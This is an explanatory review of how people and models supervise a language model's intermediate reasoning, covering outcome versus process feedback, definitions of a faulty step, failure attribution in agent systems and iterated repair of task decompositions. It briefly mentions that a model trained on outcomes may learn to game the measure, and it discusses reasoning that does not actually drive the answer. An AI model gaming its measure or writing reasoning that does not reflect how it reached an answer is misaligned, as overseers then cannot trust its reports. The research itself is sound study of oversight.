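# Supervising a model's intermediate reasoning: fixing decompositions, catching errors, judging answers and producing training signal

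## Supervising a model's reasoning and the four purposes it can serve

For hard tasks, developers usually have a language model write out some working, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Supervising the model's reasoning means reading and judging this working rather than only the answer. The supervisor may be a person or another model.

Supervising a model's reasoning can serve four purposes. A programmer may want to find out why a system keeps failing on the same kind of question. A monitoring program has to stop a run before a mistake does damage. A user has to decide whether to believe an answer, and a company training a model needs a training signal. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) classified these purposes in *Iterated Decomposition*. They worked at Ought, the lab that built the research assistant Elicit, and had noticed that the meanings of "process" and "supervision"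 varied between earlier papers.

### A small example

Suppose a paper reports a clinical trial that randomised 120 patients to three equal groups, or arms, and 6 patients withdrew from the drug arm. Someone asks a system built on a language model what share of the drug arm completed the trial. Each arm had 40 patients and 34 stayed in the drug arm, so the correct answer is 34/40 = 85%.

The system works in two parts. One call to the model reads the paper and selects a paragraph, and a second call answers the question from that paragraph. The record looks like this:

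1. Selected paragraph: the trial randomised 120 patients in equal numbers, and 6 withdrew from the drug arm. (The paragraph does not give the number of arms.)
2. The trial had two arms, so the drug arm had 120/2 = 60 patients.
3. 60 − 6 = 54 patients completed the trial.
4. 54/60 = 90%.

The example is invented, but it is based on work by Reppert and colleagues, whose system for reading trial reports often failed because its selection step chose the wrong paragraph.

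### Steps, traces and decompositions

Each of the four lines is a step, meaning one unit of the model's written work. Papers divide that work differently, so a finding about "steps" in one paper may concern a much larger or smaller piece of text than in another. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) counts each line as a step, with the final answer as the last one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) does the same, after first training its model to put line breaks in convenient places. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) treats each sentence as a step. In a program made of many model calls, a step can be a whole call, and for an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser), it can be an action.

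The trace is the full record of the steps leading to an answer. When a program makes several calls, a useful trace also includes the input to each one. Reppert and colleagues built a viewer called ICE that records the prompt, output and intermediate values of every call, so a developer can start from a bad answer and inspect the calls that produced it one at a time.

The decomposition is the way a task is divided into sub-tasks, including what information each sub-task receives. The problem in the example is the information the second call received. Finding the right paragraph and then answering from it is a sensible way to divide the task.

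When a model reasons in one pass, it writes each line with the question and all its earlier lines in view, whereas each call in a split task starts fresh with only the text the program gives it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared these two arrangements and one in between. In the first condition, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In the intermediate condition, it wrote sub-questions and answered them, still in a single pass. In the fully split condition, it listed sub-questions, a fresh call answered each one without seeing the original question, and a last call combined the answers.

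Splitting has practical advantages. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes a customer-support system in which one call reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history (a token is a word or a piece of one) and passes on the 50 to 100 that matter, so the main call can focus on the fault. The guide also warns that hand-offs lose context, as in a game of telephone. In the trial example, the paragraph was much easier to reason about than the full paper, but it lacked the one number that the second call needed.

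A model can also split the task instead of a programmer. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead model that divides up the user's query and writes instructions for other models. Early versions wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one sub-agent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. A supervisor of such a system has to judge a decomposition that no human designed and that may be different on the next run.

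### Feedback on the result and feedback on the steps

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on individual steps. For the trace above, outcome supervision would mark the answer wrong because 90% is not 85%, and process supervision would mark each line. For example, Lightman and colleagues had people label every line of a model's solution to a maths problem as positive, negative or neutral. They kept neutral for ambiguous cases, such as a line that is technically valid but a poor idea.

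In *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a theoretical paper on inspection in multi-stage processes, the learner sees the whole trajectory under both outcome and process supervision. The difference is that process supervision also labels each step as correct or incorrect. The paper also defines an intermediate regime that labels only every *k*-th step.

The two kinds of feedback can disagree. If nobody had withdrawn from the drug arm, the same false line about two arms would have led to 60/60 = 100%, the correct answer, and outcome supervision would have accepted the trace. Uesato and colleagues therefore reported final-answer error and trace error separately. Final-answer error is the share of tasks on which the final answer is wrong. Trace error is the share of correct-answer traces that contain at least one wrong step. They separated them because anyone with an answer key can filter out wrong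 answers, while bad reasoning behind a right answer is much harder to find.

The contrast applies well beyond maths problems, as Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought set out in a 2022 essay, *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood, rather than because anyone had watched a few hundred similar telescopes unfold. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to be able to trust AI systems on the same grounds, partly because a system trained on outcomes may learn to game the measure. Their method was to break a long task into short ones that each make sense alone. In their example, a person wonders whether to take iron supplements, and the steps are to clarify the question, search for papers, check each study's population and risk of bias, discard the weak studies,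 and summarise the rest.

This gives "process supervision" a range of meanings. Reppert and colleagues apply it to any way of training or deploying a model that relies on intermediate steps people can understand, so a programmer who reads a log and rewrites a prompt is doing process supervision. Lightman and colleagues use it for a kind of label, with which they train a reward model (a second model that scores solutions). A result about one does not automatically apply to the other. For example, labels that train a good scorer may not help the programmer decide which prompt to change.

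### Four goals, three supervisors, and an answer known or unknown

The taxonomy deals with this by asking three things about any case of supervision: what it is for, who does it, and whether the correct answer is available. There are four goals. Applied to the trace that ends at 90%, they ask for different things:

1. To fix the decomposition, a developer wants to learn that the selection step left out the number of arms, and what to change so that the number gets through next time.
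2. To catch errors during the run, a supervisor wants an alarm at the line about two arms, while the system can still go back to the paper.
3. To decide whether to trust the final answer, a reader wants a verdict on the 90%, and can live without knowing which line is to blame.
4. To produce a training signal, a trainer wants marks on the steps that will make the model less likely to make up a number of arms in future.

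The supervisor can be the developer, the user, a language model or a hired annotator. Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues both relied on hired annotators, who stand in for the developer without knowing how the system works.

What a supervisor can read depends on who they are. A developer who writes a program of several model calls can see everything that passes between the calls, but may not be able to see the reasoning inside each one. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who build on Claude, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers get a summary written by a different model, and on most recent models they get it only if they ask for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, in which the raw reasoning is hidden and a summary is optional. Outside developers and users of such models can therefore check only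 a summary, which could leave out a false step. Only the company, or someone running a model with public weights, can read the raw reasoning.

The last question is whether the supervisor has the ground truth, meaning the correct answer to the task. A supervisor who has it can compare the model's answer with it. Without it, Reppert and colleagues write, one can only judge the process "by its own logic and consistency". The trial example shows how little that may be worth. A supervisor who knows that the answer is 85% is suspicious before reading the trace, but one who doesn't know it finds a relevant paragraph and three lines of consistent arithmetic. Nothing in the trace contradicts the claim that there were two arms, because the third is mentioned only in the paper.

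In practice, a "known" answer is usually one that somebody wrote down, so a reference answer, the answer that a supervisor receives as correct, can be wrong. For their studies of medical trials, Reppert and colleagues had two paid workers write answers separately. A trusted member of staff then settled on a final version, in most cases with substantial changes. The team still found errors later and fixed them as they went.

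The taxonomy has 24 combinations of four goals, three supervisors and two states of knowledge. The experiments by Reppert and colleagues cover only one of them, in which the developer supervises to improve the decomposition and the correct answer is always available. This case is relatively easy because the developer can rerun the program as often as the budget allows and use the correct answers to check whether a change helped.

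### Whether the steps produced the answer

Reppert and colleagues also list ways in which the process itself can vary. One of these, which they call causality, limits what any supervisor can learn from a trace. When a model writes a chain of thought before its answer, nobody can verify from the text that the answer depended on it. But if one call writes the reasoning, and a second call must solve the task from it with no other information that would let it solve the task directly, then the reasoning was part of what caused the answer.

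Later experiments bear out the first half. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, planted a mistake in one step of its reasoning, removed everything after that step and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, only 3.9% of continuations on grade-school maths followed the mistake to a wrong answer, and 94.5% reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, 40.9% followed the mistake. The two sets used different kinds of mistake, so Jia and Mu also ran matched versions, and difficulty still accounted for nearly all of the difference. The figure for school maths is probably low because the model can still see the question and all its numbers, and has another way to reach the answer.

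How much the answer depends on the reasoning can also change partway through a trace. Scalena and colleagues stopped three reasoning models after each sentence and forced an answer, keeping only traces in which the reasoning had made a real difference. The models typically reached their final answer in one jump, around the midpoint on average, though one model often reached it within the first quarter. They then tested one of the models on competition maths by altering a fifth of the numbers in its reasoning. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the jump and in 95% when they came after it. After the jump, the model often appeared to recheck its work, but those sentences also had almost no effect on the answer.

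The second half depends on the later call having no other route to an answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' fully split arrangement did not fully meet this condition, because the last call still received the original question and could answer it without using the sub-answers. Even so, a measure of how often a planted mistake changed the final answer rose from 9.6 with ordinary chain of thought to 33.6, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8%. Much of that rise did not require separate calls. The halfway arrangement, which handles the sub-questions in a single pass, scored 28.7 with almost no loss of accuracy.

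Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, varied the other route directly. One model sent a draft answer to a second, which either had its own evidence, such as the relevant passages, or did not. Without evidence, the second model could barely answer unless it saw the message, as one would expect from Reppert and colleagues' argument. With evidence, it got 2,667 answers right on its own across 25 pairings of model and test, but seeing the message turned 297 of them into wrong ones. In the worst pairing the rate was 32%. The team examined 82 of these cases, and in 77 the new answer repeated the mistake in the message. An earlier output can therefore still cause errors when the second model has another route to the answer, though the trace alone cannot then show which route the answer took.

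In the trial example, the second call saw the question and one paragraph. The paragraph must have shaped the answer, unless the model had seen the paper in training and remembered it. The role of lines 2 to 4 is less certain, because the second call wrote them in one pass. The line about two arms may have led to 90%, or the model may have reached 90% some other way and written the line to fit. To find out, someone would have to change "two arms" to "three arms", let the model continue, and see whether the answer moves to 85%.

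## Which step counts as wrong depends on the purpose

Suppose changing "two arms" to "three arms" in that test does move the answer to 85%. The line about two arms is then both false and responsible for the wrong answer. But correcting that line fixes only this answer, because on the next paper the second call may again receive a paragraph without the number of arms. To prevent that, a developer has to fix the selection step, even though it contains no false statement.

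Researchers have used at least four definitions of a bad step, and these can produce different labels even for a four-step trace.

### Four definitions of a wrong step

The simplest target is the first false step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked physicists and language models to label solutions to hard physics questions by marking the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. The step counts even if the model later repairs the error or never uses it. In the example given to annotators, the correct label is step 2, which misstates the height from which a body falls, even though a separate mistake in step 7 determines the answer. Yeadon and colleagues chose this rule because deciding which mistake mattered most would have required a second, less reliable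 judgement.

In the trial example, the first false step is step 2, the claim about two arms. An annotator needs the whole paper to see this. An annotator who has only the selected paragraph would find the claim plausible, and under the rules shouldn't mark it false merely because the trace doesn't support it.

A second target is the decisive error, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined for teams of agents. Write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent *i* made at step *t*, replace it with a correct action, leave everything before it alone and let the later steps adjust. Call the new run τ′. Then:

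Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise.

A mistake is decisive if Δ = 1, and the earliest decisive mistake gets the label. In the trial example, correcting step 2 leads to 85%, and selecting a paragraph that gives the number of arms in step 1 most likely does too. Step 1 gets the label because it comes first.

This definition works only if the replaced step was a mistake. *HPFA* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning traces and looks for the earliest step where some replacement can recover the right answer. Taken literally, that could pick out a harmless opening line, since a good enough replacement for it would also recover the answer. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) offers a useful rule for such cases by prompting the model to prefer the first step where the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but still introduced the error. The selection call had the whole paper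 and the second call had one paragraph, so this rule also favours step 1.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the step at which failure becomes inevitable, formally the smallest *t* for which every feasible continuation of the first *t* steps fails. A mistake doesn't count yet if a later component is supposed to catch it. In their example, an agent makes up a fact, and two steps later a verifier (a component that checks the others' work) fails to catch it. They label the verifier's step, because the system could still have recovered until then.

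The trial system cannot return to the paper, so its failure becomes inevitable at step 1 unless the second call happens to guess three arms. A small change to the program would move the label. The prompt that Reppert and colleagues started from instructed the answering call to say so if the excerpt did not mention the answer. If the program fetched another paragraph when the call reported this, the system could recover from step 1, and the label would move to step 2, where the call guessed instead of reporting the gap. If a verifier also compared the trace with the paper and passed it, the label would move to the verifier. The formal rule is hard to apply strictly because a model that samples its words can often recover by luck, so in practice annotators have to judge when the system should have recovered.

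*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats missed checks the opposite way, keeping the label on the step that introduced the error, however many later steps pass it on. In one of its traces, a travel-planning agent records nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. Later checks correct a different mistake in the budget but not this one. The human label is step 73, where the agent first made the mistake, whereas under Chen and colleagues' rule it could be one of the checks. Even choosing step 73 depends on a convention, because it is the first of five records with the same mistake and the hotel in the final plan comes from step 74. *SIRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents, avoids the problem by returning a set of causes. An optional stage reduces the set to one step, only because some benchmarks (standard test sets) require a single answer.

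The remaining definition counts a step as wrong if it makes the correct answer less likely, whether or not the step is true. If the model continues many times from a given point in a trace, the share of continuations that reach the correct answer estimates the value of that point, *V*. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2024) scores a step by the square root of the ratio of *V* after the step to *V* before it.

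Suppose that in the trial example the system answers the question correctly 60% of the time, because the selection call often finds a better paragraph. With the paragraph it chose here, the second call guesses "three arms" 10% of the time, and once it has written "two arms" the final answer is never correct. Step 1 then lowers *V* from 60% to 10%, and step 2 lowers it from 10% to 0%. Step 1 is worse if we measure the fall as a difference, but step 2 is worse if we measure it as a ratio, because it leaves no chance of a correct answer. If the selection call always chose this paragraph, *V* would be 10% from the start and step 1 would not lower it, although step 1 would still be the step to repair.

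Feng and colleagues also formally define a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it, so every step of a trace with a correct answer is correct. In the version of the example where nobody withdrew and the answer of 100% was right, the line about two arms would count as correct under this definition, but Yeadon and colleagues would mark it as false. Likewise, 24 of the 237 physics solutions had a correct answer and a false step, and the mistake undermined the argument for the answer in only two of them.

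### Matching the target to the purpose

None of these definitions is right for every purpose, and a supervisor with one purpose can do without a label that another needs.

| Purpose | What to look for | How to measure success |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the decomposition | The part of the system that causes the failures | Accuracy on new questions after the change |
| Catch errors during the run | A sign of trouble that comes early enough to act on | Errors caught in time, set against false alarms on sound runs |
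| Judge the final answer | The probability that the answer is correct | Whether answers rated 80% likely are right about 80% of the time |
| Train the model | A score for each step | How well the model performs after training on the scores |

To repair a system, a developer needs to find a cause of error that recurs. Reppert and colleagues' system often reported that a paper did not mention how many patients had stuck to their treatment when it did. In all 51 such cases, the selected paragraph lacked the information. When the team supplied the right text and left the answering call unchanged, accuracy on the task rose from 53% to 77%. This applies the counterfactual test that defines a decisive error to one component across many questions, so it shows how much repairing that component could improve accuracy.

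A run-time checker doesn't have to find the step that introduced the error. In the trial example, even an alarm at step 3 could come early enough. Timing can matter a great deal in longer runs. In Zhang, Feng and colleagues' collection of failed agent runs, a median of 48 steps followed the one that introduced the error. But a checker that judges every step also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 64% of sound 20-step traces (1 − 0.95²⁰). A test that only measures whether the checker identifies the right step in failed runs would miss these false alarms.

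Correctly flagging a false step can mislead someone deciding whether to trust the answer. Rejecting every physics solution with a false step would have discarded 24 correct answers. That is a loss for a reader who needs only the number, but not for one who plans to reuse the derivation.

Training needs scores for good steps as well as bad ones, and labeling only the cause of a failure doesn't provide them. *ReCast* (2026), a method for finding the decisive error, labels every other step "non-root" and notes that such steps may still contain errors, so rewarding all of them would reward some mistakes. Marking everything after the first false step as wrong would instead penalize valid steps, such as steps 3 and 4 of the trial example, where the arithmetic is valid but the premise is false.

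Some evidence suggests that value is more useful than correctness for guiding a model. Feng and colleagues used each kind of score to decide which partial solutions a model should continue. Estimates of *V* improved results, but scores for step correctness did not, because a step can be correct and still leave the model unlikely to finish the problem. The team kept the model fixed, so the experiment didn't directly test training, where trainers often estimate *V* from rollouts, which are fresh continuations from a given step.

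### Where an error starts and where it shows

Even when everyone agrees on what kind of step to look for, a checker may flag the wrong one because the error only becomes visible later. Many checkers read forwards, checking whether each step follows from the problem and the steps already accepted, and flag the first one that doesn't. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace about a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim, and steps 3 and 4 continue with plausible immunology. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is plainly wrong, since beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. A forward-reading checker flagged step 5 instead of step 2.

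Their own method, PRO, uses prompts alone and requires no training. It has three stages:

1. A model checks each step in two directions: whether it follows from what came before, and whether it gives a valid basis for the next step.
2. If a step passes the first check and fails the second, the model splits that step and the next into smaller pieces and checks again. The earliest problem that survives becomes the suspected point of exposure.
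3. The model lists up to five possible sources, including that point. It rewrites each one, tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency, and chooses the most likely origin.

Wang and colleagues compared PRO with a forward-reading checker, using four language models. On 400 traces of school maths with human labels, PRO found the exact first error 0 to 5.8 percentage points more often. On 450 medical traces, half of which contained an inserted error, the gain was 8.4 to 14.7 points. However, PRO also accepted sound medical traces 1.8 to 10.7 points less often. Tolerating more false alarms to locate errors better may be worthwhile for a developer who already knows that a run has failed, but not for a live monitor.

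They also tested one model on an arithmetic puzzle whose size they could vary. At the smallest size, PRO scored 98.4 and the forward-reading checker 99.4. At the largest, PRO scored 56.5 and the checker 46.6. This fits the idea that errors in longer traces can go more steps before they become apparent. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment varied the size of the puzzle and did not measure the distance between where an error began and where it became apparent.

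The last stage, choosing among candidates, was essential. With one model on school maths, the full method located 68.1% of errors. Without that stage it located 44.9%, fewer than the 56.3% found by a version with none of the three additions. Checking in both directions flagged more possible errors, but these helped only when the method then traced them to a source.

A live checker can use only part of this method. It has to wait for the next step to check whether the current one supports it, and the search for the origin uses the whole trace. In the trial example, reading ahead would not help, because nothing later in the trace conflicts with "two arms".

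### How far experts agree on the location

Experts agree more often on whether a trace contains an error than on where the error is. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators independently labelled 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether there was an error in 85.9% of cases, but on the exact step in only 43.4%, or 64.3% when counting steps one apart as agreement. They disagreed mainly about how to treat exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an idea and drops it.

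Agent traces cause similar trouble. Chen and colleagues reported Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. It was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' three experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. In the much longer traces of *LongRCA Bench*, pairs of annotators chose exactly the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. (These percentages make no correction for chance, so they are not comparable with alpha.)

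Agreement was lower still when annotators could mark as many steps as they liked. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), of the steps that at least one annotator marked as causing failure, 16.2% were marked by all three annotators and 56.1% by only one. The paper treats these differences as legitimate perspectives on a failure rather than as noise.

Accuracy at locating the wrong step is hard to interpret when experts disagree about which step that is. If two experts choose the same step 43% of the time, a checker as good as an expert would score about 43% against one expert's labels. Most benchmarks settle disagreements by discussion, which gives cleaner labels, but the rejected labels may still be reasonable. Suppose half the traces have two equally defensible steps and the benchmark accepts only one. A checker that always picked a defensible step, choosing at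 random where there were two, would score 75%. A score of 30% may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks, though the exact maximum is unknown.

The physics study shows roughly how large the effect is. When they weren't given the correct answer, its eight checkers found the exact step in 26% of flawed traces on average. They found it in 38% of the 19 traces where the physicists, the labelling models and the final adjudication had all chosen the same step. Some of that difference may be because errors that everyone locates are also easier to find. Accepting answers one step away did not solve the problem, because it raised the score expected from random guessing more than it raised the checkers' scores.

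Rankings seem more reliable than absolute scores. Zhang, Feng and colleagues redrew the labels 10,000 times from their annotators' conflicting choices, and the same method came first every time. Comparing scores between benchmarks is riskier, because a method that correctly finds where an error began will lose marks on a benchmark whose labels assign the fault to the verifier.

Rerunning the system can check a label without relying on agreement between annotators. For *TrajAudit* (2026), two annotators labelled failed runs of coding agents and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (another measure that corrects for chance). They then wrote a corrected version of each labelled step, without looking at the reference solution, and let the agent continue from there. A successful rerun shows that changing the step can help, but it doesn't prove that the step was the only cause of the failure.

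## Finding and fixing a faulty decomposition

Reppert and colleagues repaired their programs by a procedure they call iterated decomposition. It runs like this:

1. Write the simplest division of the task that a model can handle. For questions about trial reports, this was one call to select a paragraph and another to answer from it.
2. Run the program on cases with known answers.
3. Score the answers.
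4. Open the traces of the wrong answers and look for the sub-task that failed.
5. Improve that sub-task. The developer can split it further, give it more context, let the model reason before it answers, or reword the prompt.

The developer repeats stages 2 to 5 until the program is good enough or the budget runs out, then tests the final version on cases held out from the repairs. Starting with a simple program keeps the traces short and provides a baseline that every later addition should improve on.

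### Swapping in a perfect component

The adherence task was to determine how well the patients in each arm of a trial had stuck to the treatment. The test set had 135 arms. In the first version of the program, a small ranking model chose the paragraph that looked most relevant, and text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, answered from it. This version got 53% right. Of the 64 wrong answers, 51 were false negatives, where the program reported that the paper didn't mention adherence because the selection step had missed the relevant paragraph.

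That count points to the selection step, but it doesn't show how much a better one would improve accuracy. The team measured this with the swap described earlier, which gave the answering call the right text and raised accuracy to 77%. The swap takes little work because a person can supply the better component's output without building the component. Improving selection alone can therefore raise accuracy to 77% at most, and fixing the remaining 23% requires work on the answering call.

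The results also suggest that selection errors were hiding errors in the answering step. If selection had been the only problem in those 51 cases, the swap would have brought accuracy to about 90%. Accuracy stayed below that, so at least 18 of the 51 answers were still wrong with the right text, unless the new text made some correct answers wrong. For instance, when some papers said that adherence was generally good and then gave figures, the answering call left out the figures. A developer can't see errors like this until selection works, so one pass through the procedure is rarely enough.

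For the repair, the team used the answering model to select paragraphs as well. They gave it each paragraph, measured how likely it was to reply that the excerpt didn't mention the answer, and kept every paragraph for which that reply was unlikely. This raised the share of relevant paragraphs kept from 9% to 76%, but accuracy only rose from 53% to 61%. Adding worked examples by experts to the prompt raised accuracy to 70%. A pass that discarded redundant paragraphs and one that added background to each paragraph in square brackets both seemed plausible, but each cut accuracy from 61% to 54%.

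A program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%, because only 56 of the 135 arms had any adherence information in the paper. That baseline beats the first version and several of the attempts in between, and the final version's 70% is only 11 points above it. Compared with the first version, the final version produced fewer false negatives (18, down from 51), but more false positives (12, up from 6) and more answers with irrelevant detail (6, up from 1).

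The same changes worked on related tasks. Accuracy rose from 40% to 70% at naming the trials in a paper and from 55% to 86% at naming their arms, with 50 cases each. On 100 questions from QASPER, a collection of questions about language-processing papers, the same method with new worked examples raised accuracy from 38% to 69%. This is good evidence that the team had fixed a general weakness in how the program used long papers. However, the new selection method did worse than the old one at identifying placebos.

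### Finding out which change helped

The placebo task asked whether a trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was.

| Program | Was there a placebo? (48 trials) | What was it? (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| First version: select a paragraph, then answer | 71% | 25% |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |
| Final decomposition | 98% | 65% |

The first version misclassified 14 trials, all of which had a placebo. The errors again came from selection. In ten cases the selected paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo, and in the other four it mentioned one without fully describing it.

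The team then wrote a program with two branches. One listed the trial's arms, described each, asked whether any looked like a placebo, and asked whether participants could tell which arm they were in. The developers had noticed that they read such papers this way themselves. The other branch went through the paper paragraph by paragraph, asking each time whether there was a placebo, and combined the answers. Together, the two branches got 98% right.

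The traces showed that almost all of the improvement came from asking the model about every paragraph. Whenever the trial-arms branch found a placebo, it concluded that patients could perhaps have guessed their group and returned "unclear". In an example run that Reppert and colleagues published, it did this even though the program had just described the placebo as coming in an identical bottle. The final answer was still correct because the rule for combining the branches ignored "unclear". Someone who looked only at the scores would have wrongly credited the elaborate branch with the success. Removing one component at a time and rerunning the program would also have exposed this.

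The keyword rule answers "no placebo" if the paper contains a phrase like "open-label", and otherwise "placebo" if it contains a word like "placebo", quoting the first sentence that matches. On 48 trials, 94% and 98% are only two trials apart, so for the yes-or-no question the decomposition did little better than a few lines of ordinary code.

Describing the placebo was harder, because the details were often scattered through the paper. The final program ranked the paragraphs by comparing them in pairs and answered from the best few. It got 13 of 20 descriptions right, compared with 5 for the first version and 2 for the keyword rule. With only 20 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 43% and 82%, but the improvement over the keyword rule is too large to be luck.

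### When the parts are right and the whole is wrong

Sometimes every sub-task succeeds and the answer is still wrong. Press and colleagues gave a name to this in 2022, the compositionality gap, which Reppert and colleagues discuss in their review of earlier work:

compositionality gap = (questions where every sub-answer is right but the final answer is wrong) ÷ (questions where every sub-answer is right)

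In the drug trial where 34 of 40 patients finished, a model might say correctly, when asked separately, that there were 120 patients, three equal arms and 6 withdrawals from the drug arm. If it then answers the whole question with 90% instead of 85%, that question adds to the gap. Press and colleagues measured a gap of around 40%. Letting the model write out its reasoning narrowed the gap, and having it pose and answer follow-up questions narrowed it further. They tested models from 2022, so the 40% is out of date, but the measure is still useful. If the gap is large, better sub-answers won't help much, and the developer should work on how the program combines them.

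Sorting failures by stage can mislead when deciding what to repair. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, had models infer the hidden rules of modified card, dice and chess games. Annotators sorted the failures of three reasoning models by cause. Depending on the game and the model, 3% to 14% of failures came from dividing the task badly and 79% to 95% from solving a sub-task incorrectly. In the rest, the model reasoned for too long or stopped too soon.

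Jin and colleagues tried a repair for each stage and found that the most useful one did not always target the most common cause of failure. In chess and blackjack, a template that fixed how the model divided the task helped most, even though bad divisions caused less than 10% of the failures there. In poker, where bad divisions were most common, worked examples for solving the sub-tasks helped more. One possible explanation is that a better division also makes the sub-tasks easier to solve. Trying a repair and measuring the result is more reliable than counting labels.

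### Having a model find the fault

Reading traces is slow. For the Who&When dataset, three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, or about 27 minutes per failure. They labelled the decisive error in each, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could find this error by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake.

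Reading the whole log at once gave the best score for naming the responsible agent (53.5%), while reading one step at a time gave the best score for naming the step (14.2%). Naming the agent is easier partly because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an agent can act many times, so a guess can be wrong about the step and still name the right agent. Random guessing would find the step 19% of the time in the automatically generated systems, whose logs had at most ten steps, and 4% in the hand-built system. On the short logs, reading everything at once did worse than random guessing. On the longest logs, of about 100 steps, every method scored close to zero.

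The results were more useful in aggregate. Across all the failures of the hand-built system, each method attributed failures to the web-browsing agent most often, and so did the experts. That may be enough for a developer deciding which component to work on next.

The scores are low partly because the logs recorded each agent's output but not its input. Chen and colleagues judged that this made at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably. In the trial example, a log of outputs would include the claim that there were two arms, but a reader would need the input to that call to see that the paragraph didn't give the number of arms.

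The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures from three systems, with the full input to every call. A model with tools to search the trace identified the step at fault 17% of the time and the agent at fault 54% of the time when it had only the outputs. With the full record, which adds the inputs and a description of how the system is set up, it identified the step 30% of the time and the agent 66% of the time. Removing only the inputs from the full record eliminated most of this gain.

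They also let the model test its suspicions by rerunning the system from a suspected step. This helped a little more:

| Method | Agent, correct answer given | Agent, no answer | Step, correct answer given | Step, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the full trace | 65.9% | 59.1% | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| Search and rerun | 66.7% | 60.6% | 33.3% | 27.6% |

Bad decompositions seem to be among the hardest faults to find. One of the three systems, Magentic-One, has a central planner that divides the task among specialised agents. Its failures mostly began early, while it was planning and assigning work. The model located only 8% of the errors in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third. A late error often produces something visibly wrong, such as a failed command, while a bad plan can look reasonable for many steps.

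Methods published later in 2026 do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the point where the failure became visible, traces backwards through the information that led to it, and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves. This gives a shortlist of up to four steps, and a model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Without being given the task's correct answer, the method found the step that caused the failure in 32.8% of the Who&When failures from the hand-built system and 50.0% of the others. In the same comparison, the simple step-by-step reading scored 6.9% and 17.8%.

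These gains came from the method, since the model was still GPT-4o. When Liao and colleagues replaced it with newer models from DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, accuracy on the step fell. They may have tuned their prompts to GPT-4o, so the drop is weak evidence about how well newer models diagnose failures in general.

In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) prompted newer models directly on a different benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the step in 32.7% of cases and Gemini-3.1-Flash in 23.3%. Small models trained for the task did much better, with *StepFinder* (2026) reaching 52.7% and ASCon 63.3%. Training such a model requires labelled failures, which the developer of a new system rarely has. Neither group reported prompting the strongest models of late 2026, so a developer who uses one might do better than these figures suggest.

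At these rates, an automated diagnosis only lists steps that may be at fault. The developer can check each one by correcting its output and rerunning the remaining steps, as Reppert and colleagues did with the selection step.

### Having a model make the repair

Other methods automate the whole loop and let a model rewrite the program's prompts. *GEPA* (2025) introduced one that several later papers build on. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) gives a plain account of how it works:

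1. Run the current prompts on a few training cases.
2. Give the traces, the scores and any written feedback to a second model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites a prompt.
3. Test the new version, and if it looks promising, score it on a separate validation set. The second model never sees the validation cases.
4. Keep every version that does best on at least one validation case, and pick the next one to revise from among them.

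The last rule keeps a prompt that is mediocre overall but solves a case that the others fail. The second model can then combine what different prompts do well.

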